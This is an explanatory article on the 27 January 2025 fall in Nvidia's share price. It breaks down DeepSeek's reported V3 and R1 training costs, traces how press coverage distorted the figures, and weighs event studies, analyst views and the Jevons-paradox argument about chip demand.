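# The January 2025 Nvidia Stock Crash and DeepSeek's Reported Training Cost

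## How DeepSeek's cost figure reached the stock market, December 2024 to 26 January 2025

On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, the American company that sells most of the chips used for artificial intelligence, fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. In most accounts, the cause was DeepSeek, an AI laboratory in Hangzhou, China, that had reported training a competitive model for about $5.6 million.

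Nvidia designs GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. AI developers use them for training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output, and takes weeks or months on thousands of linked chips before the model is released. Inference is running the finished model to answer users, and each question adds to the total cost. A single answer usually took little computation until late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning" model that uses far more because it writes a long series of intermediate steps before answering.

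Nvidia's customers buy GPUs as capital expenditure, and a handful of very large technology companies brought in most of its high-margin revenue. Jeffrey Emanuel, a former hedge-fund analyst, estimated that in January 2025 its shares traded at about 20 times expected sales for that year. At that price, investors were paying mostly for sales in later years, which depended on how much those few companies would keep spending on data centres. A changed forecast could therefore move the share price a long way even if current orders did not change.

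Taboga (2026) argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that if a laboratory can train and serve a leading model for a small fraction of what analysts had assumed, then that forecast includes too many chips and too much capital expenditure. This holds only if the number of models and how much people use them stay roughly as forecast.

### The $5.576 million calculation

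DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024 and reported its training cost in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It calculated the cost by counting the GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour) in each stage of training and multiplying them by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The GPUs were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with reduced bandwidth between chips, which Nvidia made for sale to China under US export rules.

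| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text, took almost 96% of the hours and used 14.8 trillion tokens. Context extension then let V3 handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and post-training made it an assistant that follows instructions.

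The total of 2,788,000 GPU-hours is consistent with the hardware that DeepSeek described. A cluster of 2,048 H800s would take about 1,361 hours, or 57 days, to supply it. Pre-training alone would take 54 days, in line with DeepSeek's statement that it took less than two months. This consistency does not establish that DeepSeek counted every hour.

Much of the saving came from the design. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because it is a "mixture of experts" model, in which a routing step selects a few of many sub-networks to process each token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which need less memory and time than longer formats. Its engineers scheduled data transfers between chips to run while the chips were computing, which helps when the links between chips are slow.

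The total covers only part of what V3 cost to make, and DeepSeek was open about this. The report states that the total covers the official training run and leaves out earlier research and ablations (trial runs in which researchers change or remove one component to measure its effect). It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the cluster, except insofar as the assumed rent stands in for that purchase. The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rate, not a record of rent DeepSeek paid; at $3, the same hours would come to $8.4 million. V3's post-training also used reasoning from a model in the R1 series that DeepSeek already had in-house, and the calculation has no separate line for building that model.

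Taboga notes that later analyses cast doubt on DeepSeek's cost claims, which were mostly self-reported, while Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* found it implausible that the company had misreported its GPU hours. Taken at face value, DeepSeek's total was very low compared with the compute costs of other models. Taboga cites estimates from the Stanford AI Index, an annual survey, of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. These are 14 to 34 times DeepSeek's total, and they are a fairer comparison than the billions that whole companies spend because they also cover only the computation for a single model.

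### DeepSeek-R1 and its price

The $5.576 million figure is for V3. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model released a week before the crash, started from V3's base model and was trained further, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. DeepSeek published the cost of this further training only after the crash, in a later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took 147,000 H800 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour. Of this, $202,000 was for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, $10,000 for creating training data and $82,000 for R1 itself. The table again leaves out the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with A100 chips. Adding the $294,000 to V3's total gives about $5.87 million. Calling $5.6 million "the cost of R1" therefore names the wrong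 model, though the amount is about right if it covers only the final training runs.

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on 20 January and claimed performance on par with OpenAI's o1. The published scores support this for mathematics and programming. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1, and 97.3% against 96.4% on MATH-500, also a set of competition problems. Its rating in Codeforces programming contests was 2,029 to o1's 2,061. o1 kept a lead on graduate-level science questions (75.7% to 71.5%) and a much larger one on short factual questions (47.0% to 30.1%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble reaching o1 from mainland China, so the scores don't come from one tester working under the same conditions. Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two unnamed models, provided better evidence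 on 24 January. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in the ranking that corrects for style.

R1 was also an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run them, and the MIT licence allowed commercial use. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for access through its API, the interface that programmers use. VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* listed o1's prices as $15 and $60, each about 27 times R1's.

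After the low training cost reported in December, R1 added some evidence that inference could be cheap too. Investors could have learned little about chips from a low price alone, because a company can sell below cost to win customers. R1's open weights weaken that explanation. Taboga points out that other firms could download the model and offer it themselves, so the cost of renting chips set a bound on the price of serving it.

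### The week of 20 January

On 21 January President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion venture led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank to build AI infrastructure in the United States. For anyone forecasting chip demand, a plan on that scale was hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's release of R1 the day before. R1 performed near the frontier, and its base model had been trained on 2,048 export-grade GPUs in two months.

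DeepSeek's free app was meanwhile climbing Apple's US chart, and by Monday 27 January it had overtaken ChatGPT at the top. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's emergence a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Washington in 1957. Around midday that Monday, an AFP report, which Fortune ran as *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025), said DeepSeek had spent only $5.6 million on "developing its model" and compared this with the billions that American technology companies had put into AI. This wording was looser than the technical report's, and the comparison set the cost of one training run against spending on whole programmes of research, chips and buildings.

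One piece of the weekend's commentary, Emanuel's essay originally titled "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock", dealt directly with Nvidia's shares. Emanuel started writing on the afternoon of Friday 24 January and had written nearly 12,000 words by early Saturday morning, according to a MarketWatch profile reposted as *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*. The software developer Willison (2025) confirms the original title in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*. Shorting a share means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back for less.

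Emanuel firmly believed in AI, and said so, but he questioned why one company should keep most of the profit from it. Nvidia's overall gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its goods, was about 75%. He attributed this to four advantages: reliable drivers; CUDA, the framework in which most GPU specialists write their programs; fast links between chips; and research funded by high profits. He thought each was vulnerable to competition. The start-up Cerebras makes a single chip some 57 times the area of an H100, which removes much of the need for fast links. Google, Amazon and Microsoft, all large Nvidia customers, were designing their own chips, and newer software tools let programmers write code once and run it on hardware from several makers.

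Emanuel listed DeepSeek last among the threats to Nvidia. He cited the training cost of just over $5 million and an estimate from online discussion that DeepSeek trained its models about 45 times more efficiently than its rivals. Taken naively, he wrote, this meant dividing total demand for computation by some large number, perhaps 25 or 30. He saw some truth in the optimists' reply that exponential growth soon makes up for a one-off division. If demand doubled every year, making up for a division by 25 would take between four and five years, which is a long time for shareholders who have paid for growth in advance. His case ultimately rested on the share price, which left little room for disappointment. Sales growth of 85% when investors hoped for more than 100%, or a gross margin of 70% instead of 75%, might be enough to hurt the stock.

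The essay's weakest passage is about cost. Emanuel repeated a 45-fold estimate that was already circulating and that he thought about right, rather than deriving it himself. He also contrasted Meta's purchases of 100,000 H100s with a better model trained on "2k H100s" for a little over $5 million. DeepSeek reported using H800s, and the $5 million is a notional rental cost for 57 days. Buying 2,048 H100s at the price Emanuel quoted, close to $40,000 each, would cost about $82 million.

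Thirty-five people read Emanuel's post on the first day. It then spread very fast, according to a MarketWatch account excerpted in Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*. The investors Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant shared it with their 1.8 million and 2.6 million followers, and a thread by a Dropbox executive that linked to it drew more than 13 million views. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine called it a "candidate for the most impactful short research report ever". Emanuel noticed many readers in San Jose, supposed that they were Nvidia employees who owned shares, and believed he had persuaded some of them to sell. This is a guess based on readers' locations, with no trading data to support it. The timing fits, since the essay appeared after the market closed on Friday and spread before it opened on Monday, but the DeepSeek app's rise and the wider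 alarm about DeepSeek came in the same few days.

### When attention peaked

Posts on the social network Bluesky give some idea of when different groups began discussing DeepSeek. In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) tracked posts containing "deepseek" or "deep seek" in 17 communities from 1 January to 1 March 2025. These posts rose slightly soon after 20 January in the groups closest to AI practice (AI research, general AI, computer science and engineering), but stayed flat in most other groups until 27 January.

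Huynh and colleagues treat 27 January as the peak of mainstream attention, based on outside events that include the fall in share prices. Engagement in their own data peaked a day later, on Tuesday 28 January, in ten of the eleven groups with enough repeat posting for a reliable estimate. Part of the delay arises because their measure counts a user as engaged for 24 hours after each post. Even allowing for this, most of the posts behind the Tuesday peak were written after trading opened in New York on Monday. Much of the public attention to DeepSeek may therefore have resulted from the crash.

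The same data suggest that the news reached economists late. On 27 January, users in the economics group began discussing DeepSeek, independently of the accounts they followed, at about 342 times their usual rate, compared with 19 times for AI researchers. The economics group's very low usual rate inflates its multiple, and Bluesky users are not a sample of fund managers. Still, one would expect this pattern if specialists had been discussing DeepSeek for a week and people who think about markets had not.

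This only partly explains why share prices reacted late. DeepSeek had published the $5.576 million figure on 26 December, along with the GPU hours, the assumed rental price and the costs it excluded. The New York market was open for four days after R1's release, from 21 to 24 January, before the Monday of the crash. If share prices absorb public information when it appears, a month-old cost figure should not have moved them. Taboga describes the reaction as delayed until the first adoption data and outside analyses had circulated, but neither changed the figure. It remains unclear why professional investors, with billions at stake in forecasts of chip demand, would have needed an app chart and a blog post to act on it.

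## What fell and what rose on 27 January 2025

The selling began in Asia and Europe, hours before New York opened, and from the start it hit mainly companies tied to the AI build-out. SoftBank, one of the leaders of Stargate, lost 8.3% in Tokyo. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits onto advanced chips, lost 7% in Amsterdam. Broad indices hardly moved. *Tech stocks fall sharply* (Choe, 2025) reports declines of 0.3% in France, 0.5% in Germany and 0.1% in Shanghai.

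US stocks fell less than premarket trading had suggested. Before the open, futures (contracts that let investors trade an index outside market hours) were down 4.5% for the Nasdaq 100, 2.3% for the S&P 500 and 1% for the Dow Jones Industrial Average, according to Gülen (2025), in *How DeepSeek triggered Nasdaq’s 4.5% drop*. The Nasdaq 100 closed down 3.0% and the S&P 500 down 1.5%. The Dow was up 0.4% by 2:02 p.m.

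Nvidia's shares kept falling while the rest of the market steadied. The Edge Malaysia reported that they were down as much as 13% soon after the market opened, a loss of about $465 billion and already a record. The fall had passed 15% by midday, according to an AFP report in Fortune, and reached 17.4% in the early afternoon. The shares closed at $118.42, down from $142.62 on Friday. According to Fintool, 819 million shares were traded, up from 235 million on Friday.

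### The size of the record

The closing price was $24.20 below Friday's, a fall of 16.97%. Multiplying $24.20 by the number of Nvidia shares gives the loss in market value. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025), in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, reported $593 billion. The less rounded figure in Dawn's *Chinese DeepSeek sparks global AI sell-off, Nvidia loses about $593bn of value* (2025) is $592.7 billion, which implies about 24.49 billion shares:

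$24.20 × 24.49 billion = $592.7 billion

Other outlets gave $589 billion, probably because they used a different closing price, though a lower share count of about 24.3 billion would also produce that number. Baystreet.ca's *Nvidia’s Market Cap Drops By A Record $589 Billion* gives a price of $118.58, which is 16 cents higher, and the 16.86% fall in *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) matches that price. The loss per share is then $24.04, and the same 24.49 billion shares give $588.7 billion. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* also used $118.58 and rounded up. It is unclear why outlets reported two closing prices, but the difference changes the loss by less than 1%.

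Nvidia also held the previous record for a one-day loss in market value, $279 billion in September 2024, when its shares fell 9%. Before that, the largest one-day losses were Meta's $232 billion in 2022 and Apple's $182 billion in 2020. The January loss was 2.1 times the September one, mainly because the percentage fall was nearly twice as large.

Company size matters more when comparing dollar losses over longer periods. At Friday's value of $3.49 trillion, each percentage point Nvidia fell erased about $35 billion. *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reports that the company had added nearly $3 trillion of that value in three years. At the start of those three years, a 17% fall would have erased less than $100 billion and set no record. The chipmaker Broadcom fell slightly more than Nvidia on the same day, 17.4%, but lost about $200 billion. In percentage terms, Nvidia's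 fall was its worst since 16 March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic.

### The wider sell-off

Shares fell in the companies that supply AI developers with computing, from chipmakers to builders of servers and data centres to power companies. The table gives closing changes except where it states a time. *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) is the source for several of them.

| Company or index | Change | Source |
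|---|---|---|
| **Chips and chipmaking equipment** | | |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | Carew and colleagues |
| Marvell | −19.1% | Carew and colleagues |
| Broadcom | −17.4% | Carew and colleagues |
| TSMC (US-listed shares) | more than −15%, mid-afternoon | McKenna |
| ASML (Amsterdam) | −7% | Choe |
| **Servers, cloud and data centres** | | |
| Vertiv | −29.9% | Carew and colleagues |
| Oracle | −13.8% | Carew and colleagues |
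| Dell and Super Micro | at least −8.7% each | NBC DFW |
| **Power** | | |
| Vistra | −28.3% | Carew and colleagues |
| GE Vernova | −21.5% | Hansen and Alpert |
| Constellation Energy | −20.8% | Carew and colleagues |
| **Large technology companies** | | |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | Carew and colleagues |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | Carew and colleagues |
| Amazon | +0.2% | Taboga |
| Meta | +1.9% | Hansen and Alpert |
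| Apple | +3.3% | Hansen and Alpert |
| **Indices** | | |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor | −9.2% | Carew and colleagues |
| Nasdaq Composite | −3.1% | Baystreet.ca |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | Baystreet.ca |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +0.4%, 2:02 p.m. | Choe |

TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, may have finished the day with a smaller loss than the table shows. Broadcom was down more than 19% at about the same time and then recovered some of the loss. Shares in the chip companies Micron, AMD and Arm also fell sharply.

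Many shares outside AI rose. Hansen and Alpert report that large American "value" companies, whose shares are cheap relative to their profits and assets, gained 1.69%, while large "growth" companies lost 3.11%. AT&T gained 6% after publishing its results. Investors also bought government bonds, which pushed the yield on ten-year US Treasuries down from 4.62% to 4.53%.

### How well the training cost fits

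If investors lowered their forecasts of chip demand, as Taboga argues, shares in companies that sell computing should have fallen, and shares in companies that buy it may have risen. Most of the losses in the table fit this explanation.

Power companies provide the best evidence for it. Vistra and Constellation sell electricity and do not compete with DeepSeek, so a better Chinese chatbot is not in itself a reason to sell their shares. Their prices had risen because investors expected data centres to need a great deal of power. Constellation, for example, had said it would restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to supply Microsoft. Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power all rose, which suggests investors were not abandoning utilities in general.

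Among the buyers of chips, Meta and Amazon gained, but Microsoft and Alphabet, which buy just as heavily, fell. Microsoft and Alphabet also rent out computing through their cloud businesses and have a stake in models that compete with R1, Alphabet through Gemini and Microsoft through its investment in OpenAI. Cheap models could therefore reduce their revenue as well as their expenses. Meta's gain is hard to interpret because its shares had also reached a record on Friday, after the company announced that it would raise its capital expenditure to as much as $65 billion in 2025, and Monday's news suggested that such spending might be unnecessary.

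Alphabet and Microsoft, which sell AI models, lost far less than Nvidia, Vistra or Vertiv. This suggests that fear of Chinese competition was not the main cause of the falls, since American sellers of AI models would then be expected to lose most. That fear was the theme of some early coverage, including *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership*, a report from Asia by Vishnoi and Hsu (2025). The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies most exposed to a rival model, had no listed shares, and Alphabet and Microsoft earn most of their money elsewhere.

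The size of the fall suggests that few investors took the cost comparison literally. If investors had expected spending on chips to shrink by anything like the 14- to 34-fold gap in training costs, Nvidia would have lost most of its value. A fall of 17% would make sense if they saw, for instance, a one-in-three chance that the company was worth half what they had thought.

### Timing, earnings and crowded positions

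The month's delay is still the main problem with the training-cost explanation. UBS's *Tech stocks slide on DeepSeek concerns* reminded clients that V3 had already been computationally efficient and had outperformed established models. Two days after R1's release, AI-related shares in the United States rallied sharply on the Stargate announcement, although investors who bought that Wednesday could have known both the training cost and R1's prices. The rally weakens the argument that the training cost only mattered once R1 showed what could be built on such a cheap base.

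Something else must have changed by Monday, and the app's rise and the weekend's commentary are the obvious candidates. The cost of using R1 got as much attention as the cost of training V3. Carew and colleagues cited DeepSeek's own claim that R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than o1, depending on the task. UBS cited both possible price wars among AI companies and doubts about capital expenditure to explain the fall.

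Upcoming earnings reports and a Federal Reserve meeting may have made investors more nervous. The companies due to report that week made up 31.6% of the S&P 500's market value, according to MNI's *DeepSeek Success Roils US Markets*. CME Group's *Market Reflections* lists caution before these events as an additional reason for selling. It can't have been a large reason for Nvidia's fall, because everyone knew the dates in advance, Nvidia was not due to report that week, and Apple and Meta both rose even though they were.

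Crowded positions may better explain why the falls were so deep. When many investors hold the same shares after a long rise, bad news can lead them to sell together, and the price may drop further than the news alone would justify. Nvidia had gained 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024. McKenna notes that Vistra was the second-best performer in the S&P 500 in 2024 and Constellation the tenth. Oracle and SoftBank had jumped on the Stargate announcement only days before, and now lost recent gains.

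The winners of 2024 were mostly suppliers of computing, so many of their losses could be explained either by lower expected demand for chips or by investors cutting their holdings of popular AI shares. Palantir's fall is better explained by the second than by DeepSeek's training cost, because Palantir sells software that runs on AI models and cheaper models should reduce its costs. Its shares had gained 340% in 2024, the most in the S&P 500, and were down 7% by mid-afternoon on 27 January.

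### Event studies and official analyses

An event study tries to separate the effect of news from other influences on share prices. Taboga's table for DeepSeek measures changes from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January, so it covers only Monday's trading. That day, semiconductor shares worldwide lost 12.0%, technology shares 4.2% and the world market 0.9%. In China, Alibaba gained 2.9%, Tencent 1.4% and Xiaomi 0.7%. All three develop AI models, so their gains could reflect optimism about Chinese competitiveness as well as about cheaper AI.

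Taboga warns against treating these numbers as DeepSeek's effect. They are unadjusted returns, the window's boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, and other news, especially from the earnings season, came out at the same time. That news could have pushed prices in either direction, so he does not accept the declines even as an upper limit on DeepSeek's effect.

Adjusting for the general market makes little difference for Nvidia. If its shares normally move twice as much as the S&P 500, the index's 1.46% fall would account for a fall of about 2.9% in Nvidia, leaving about 14 percentage points unexplained. This slightly overstates the market's effect, because Nvidia's own fall pulled the index down. An event study in the conference paper *DeepSeek R1’s Breakthrough Impact on Semiconductor Markets* also found a significant negative reaction among American semiconductor shares.

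*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary draft, makes a fuller adjustment using a three-factor model. The model predicts each share's return from the market's return, the gap in returns between small and large companies, and the gap in returns between value and growth companies. The last factor matters here because value shares rose on 27 January while growth shares fell. The "abnormal" return is the part the model does not predict. From 21 to 28 January, AI providers and hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%, and those that had talked more about generative AI in earlier earnings calls did worse.

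That average is a poor guide to the size of Nvidia's loss. Zhao's group contains seven large technology companies and every firm in two broad industries, computers and electronic equipment, and many of these firms have little to do with AI. The window also includes the Stargate rally and the first day of the rebound. The link with earlier talk about AI is more useful because it shows that firms with greater exposure lost more, even after the adjustment.

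It was also unusual for a model release to hurt AI-related shares. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures a company's exposure by how closely its share price moves with growth in actual AI use. In the five days around releases by leading developers, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7% on average. This result is only loosely comparable with January 2025, because the average does not isolate DeepSeek and the exposed companies are not mainly chip suppliers (exposure is highest in retail). Still, it suggests that investors reacted to something particular about DeepSeek's models rather than to the release of another capable model.

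The IMF and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, described the episode but did not measure it. A footnote in the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2025) calls it a "more targeted sell-off" than the later one over tariffs. It attributes the sell-off to a potentially lower-cost model that made investors question a rally built on large planned investments in AI. The BIS's *Markets caught in cross-currents* (2025) gives the episode less weight. It mentions jittery markets in late January and counts AI among several disturbances that did not end the generally positive mood.

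None of this work separates the effect of the training cost from that of the other news about DeepSeek. Cheap training, low prices for users and free weights can all reduce what companies pay for a given amount of AI, so all three could depress the shares of the same suppliers. Zhao's other main result is that, among companies that use AI, those with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to those with low exposure, or roughly $200 billion across 733 firms. The gain was larger for companies short of finance and for those with secrets to protect, and Zhao attributes it to open weights, which let a company run a capable model cheaply on its own machines. R1 appealed to these companies because it was cheap to use, and it would have appealed just as much if DeepSeek had spent ten times as much on training.

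## How analysts, the press and investors read the $5.6 million figure

Investors who sold Nvidia on 27 January did not have to publish their reasons, so the closest record is what brokers and fund managers wrote for clients that day and in the following weeks. The investment bank Jefferies thought DeepSeek "punctures some of the capex euphoria" that had followed the Stargate and Meta announcements, according to TechCrunch's roundup *DeepSeek ‘punctures’ tech spending plans, and what analysts are saying* (2025). It expected that AI companies would find it harder to justify ever larger capital expenditure, and that data-centre revenue and profit could grow more slowly. Jefferies also thought a shift towards efficiency could reduce AI capital expenditure in 2026, according to Kaohoon International's *DeepSeek Sparks Selloff, Analysts Split on AI’s Future*.

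Srini Pajjuri of the brokerage Raymond James questioned the need for large GPU clusters, BusinessDay reported. Deutsche Bank told clients that DeepSeek's claim that it did not need leading-edge hardware challenged the earnings outlook for AI. The Swiss bank Lombard Odier expected a cyclical downturn in GPUs into 2026 and saw more promise in internet platforms and in devices that run AI locally.

These firms earn money from advice and trading whether their clients buy or sell, so they had less at stake than chip companies and their customers. Their views were mixed. Jefferies also called the market's reaction "largely overdone", and Ed Mills, Pajjuri's colleague at Raymond James, argued that efficiency could raise demand for computing. Confino (2025) quotes both in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*.

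### From a cheap training run to Nvidia's profits

To get from $5.6 million to lower profits at Nvidia, a seller had to believe several things.

1. DeepSeek trained a near-frontier model for about $5.6 million. This is sound if it refers only to the final training run.
2. Other laboratories can do the same. This was likely, because DeepSeek had published its methods. Analysts at Oppenheimer expected the large cloud companies to adopt any that proved useful.
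3. Cheaper final runs greatly reduce the computing a laboratory needs. This is weak, because laboratories also use GPUs for experiments and inference. If final runs take up a tenth of a laboratory's computing, making them ten times cheaper reduces the total by only 9%. The reduction is larger if the same methods make experiments and inference cheaper too.
4. Laboratories keep the savings instead of training stronger models. This is also weak, since leading laboratories were competing to have the best model.
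5. Users do not respond to lower prices by using much more AI. In January 2025 nobody had good evidence either way.
6. Nvidia bears the loss, through fewer sales or lower prices. This follows if total demand for chips falls, but Nvidia could also lose in a growing market if customers no longer needed its most expensive products.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought the news cast doubt on the most optimistic forecasts for Nvidia, at least in the near term. One of Nvidia's main advantages was its ability to link many chips so that they work as one. DeepSeek's engineers got good results from weaker links by programming 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication between chips. Thompson thought this showed that paying Nvidia more was not the only way to get a better model. He still expected cheaper AI to raise usage in the long run.

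### What the figure left out

After spending much of the weekend reading DeepSeek's papers, Stacy Rasgon, who covers chip companies for the research firm Bernstein, wrote that it was "categorically false" that China had duplicated OpenAI for $5 million. Langer (2025) reproduces his note at length in *Finanshus*. The $5.6 million figure assumed a rental price, left out earlier research and experiments, and was for V3, although R1 caused most of the alarm. Rasgon blamed the panic on a misunderstanding of the figure and on two real developments. DeepSeek had used R1's output to train small models that performed well, and it charged 20 to 40 times less than OpenAI for equivalent models.

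Bank of America called the $5.58 million claim "misleading" because of the same omissions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That criticism applies more to the news coverage than to DeepSeek, which had listed the main exclusions beside the figure.

Several outlets attributed the cost to R1. A CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2025) gave "R1's self-reported training cost" as less than $6 million, although DeepSeek had not yet reported any cost for R1. Wccftech (2025) made the same mistake and added that R1 had needed just 2,000 H800s. Confino wrote that DeepSeek had developed R1 on "an alleged $6 million budget", which sounds like the cost of a whole project.

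The comparisons were often worse. CNBC compared the figure with the billions that Silicon Valley companies spend on building models, and Confino compared it with the billions invested in those companies. Quartz correctly linked the figure to V3, but wrote that it covered development as well as training and contrasted it with US firms' spending on tens of thousands of H100s. Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek*, made a closer comparison, putting the cost at 3% to 5% of what OpenAI had reportedly spent on developing o1, which implies $120 million to $200 million for o1.

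Naming the wrong model barely affected the amount, but comparing one training run with a company's budget made the cost gap look far larger. The $65 billion that Meta might spend on capital projects in 2025 is more than 11,000 times the $5.6 million reported for training V3, whereas the Stanford estimates for training single models are 14 to 34 times that figure. Even the smaller gap is large, so correcting the press did not refute the argument of investors who sold Nvidia shares.

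The highest estimate of DeepSeek's full spending came from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion in total capital expenditure and $944 million to operate. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. They believed it had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. It had also ordered many more H20s, which Nvidia could still sell to China.

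These outside estimates don't give a truer cost for V3, because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and the two used them for trading, research and inference as well as training. V3's cluster of 2,048 GPUs would be about 4% of the estimated total. But if the estimate is roughly right, it weakens the case for selling Nvidia's stock, because even a laboratory known for its efficiency wanted tens of thousands of the company's chips.

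Some critics doubted that DeepSeek had trained V3 on only the chips it reported. Citi questioned whether it had managed without more advanced GPUs, and Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Thompson suspected that Wang had misread an earlier claim about 50,000 Hopper chips, which include H800s. He also argued that the reported GPU-hours were enough. By his figures, V3 needs about 333 billion arithmetic operations per token, or 4.9 × 10²⁴ for 14.8 trillion tokens. At full speed, 2,048 H800s could do that in about 14 days. Pre-training took 54 days, so the chips needed to average only about 27% of their theoretical peak. The token count is DeepSeek's own, but if it is right, the calculation gives no reason to assume a hidden cluster.

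The critics also overestimated the additional resources R1 required. Rasgon presumed they were substantial, and Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left out the amount of computation because it would reveal more GPUs than the company had suggested. DeepSeek later reported 147,000 GPU-hours for R1, about 5% of V3's total, although this figure excludes preparatory experiments.

### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

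Late the night before the crash, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. The economist William Stanley Jevons had argued in 1865 that people burn more fuel when they use it more efficiently. Microsoft was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres and needed investors to believe that customers would use them. Thompson thought Nadella was almost certainly addressing the stock market.

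Others who made the argument also stood to gain if it was right. Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, many of which would benefit from cheaper AI. Yicai Global's *ASML CEO Sees DeepSeek as "Good News" for Semiconductor Producers* quoted Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of ASML, as saying that "lowering cost has always contributed to more volume". ASML's sales depend on that volume. C.J. Muse of the brokerage Cantor Fitzgerald called DeepSeek's announcement "very bullish" and advised clients to buy Nvidia if it fell. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, wrote that the markets were "getting it wrong", according to Fortune.

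BusinessDay presented Sandeep Deshpande of JPMorgan as expecting efficiency to increase AI adoption and demand for Nvidia's chips. But *Is Nvidia in Danger?* (2025) quotes a more cautious line, in which he wrote that investment in AI "may be over-hyped" and that AI could become more efficient. A JPMorgan note described in *JPM sees 'bargains' amid DeepSeek impact, highlights 3 chip stocks* (2025) helps explain the confusion. The bank's analysts thought an AI assistant that ran on laptops and phones could be very good for makers of chipmaking equipment. The one bad outcome they saw was that businesses would adopt efficient models and spend less on AI chips, while consumer demand would not grow enough to compensate. JPMorgan was recommending shares in three European equipment makers at the time.

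Whether Jevons's argument applies depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage by which use rises when price falls by one per cent. If use is proportional to price to the power −*e*, then spending, which is price multiplied by use, is proportional to price to the power 1 − *e*. Cutting the price to a tenth therefore multiplies spending by 10 to the power *e* − 1.

| *e* | Use after a tenfold price cut | Spending after the cut |
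|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | one tenth |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | about a third |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.3 | 20 times as much | double |

If prices fall because each task needs a tenth as many chips, and chip prices stay the same, demand for chips changes in proportion to total spending. Jevons's argument therefore requires *e*, the price elasticity of demand, to exceed 1. Taking the cost figure literally and dividing future chip sales by ten, because models cost a tenth as much, assumes that *e* is zero. Few people would defend that assumption, but values between zero and 1.3 were open to argument.

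Historical examples did not settle the question. Menaldo, in *What China's DeepSeek breakthrough really means for the future of AI*, pointed to steel, where the Bessemer process lowered prices and raised consumption so much that total spending grew. Blockworks' *Friday paradoxical charts* used a closer precedent, cloud computing, where costs fell by as much as 25% a year in the 2010s while providers' revenue rose by as much as 70%. If both figures came from the same year and price explained all the growth, *e* would be about 2.8. But many companies were probably moving to the cloud anyway, which would make *e* far lower.

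The same Blockworks newsletter gave the sceptics' objection that Jevons's argument works only if cost is what limits use, and nobody yet knew whether that was true of AI. If companies were holding back because the models made too many mistakes, cheaper models would win over few of them. Blockworks also recalled Cisco, the internet equipment maker whose shares collapsed after the dotcom boom, an example of how shareholders who pay too much for a technology's supplier can lose money even as use of the technology grows.

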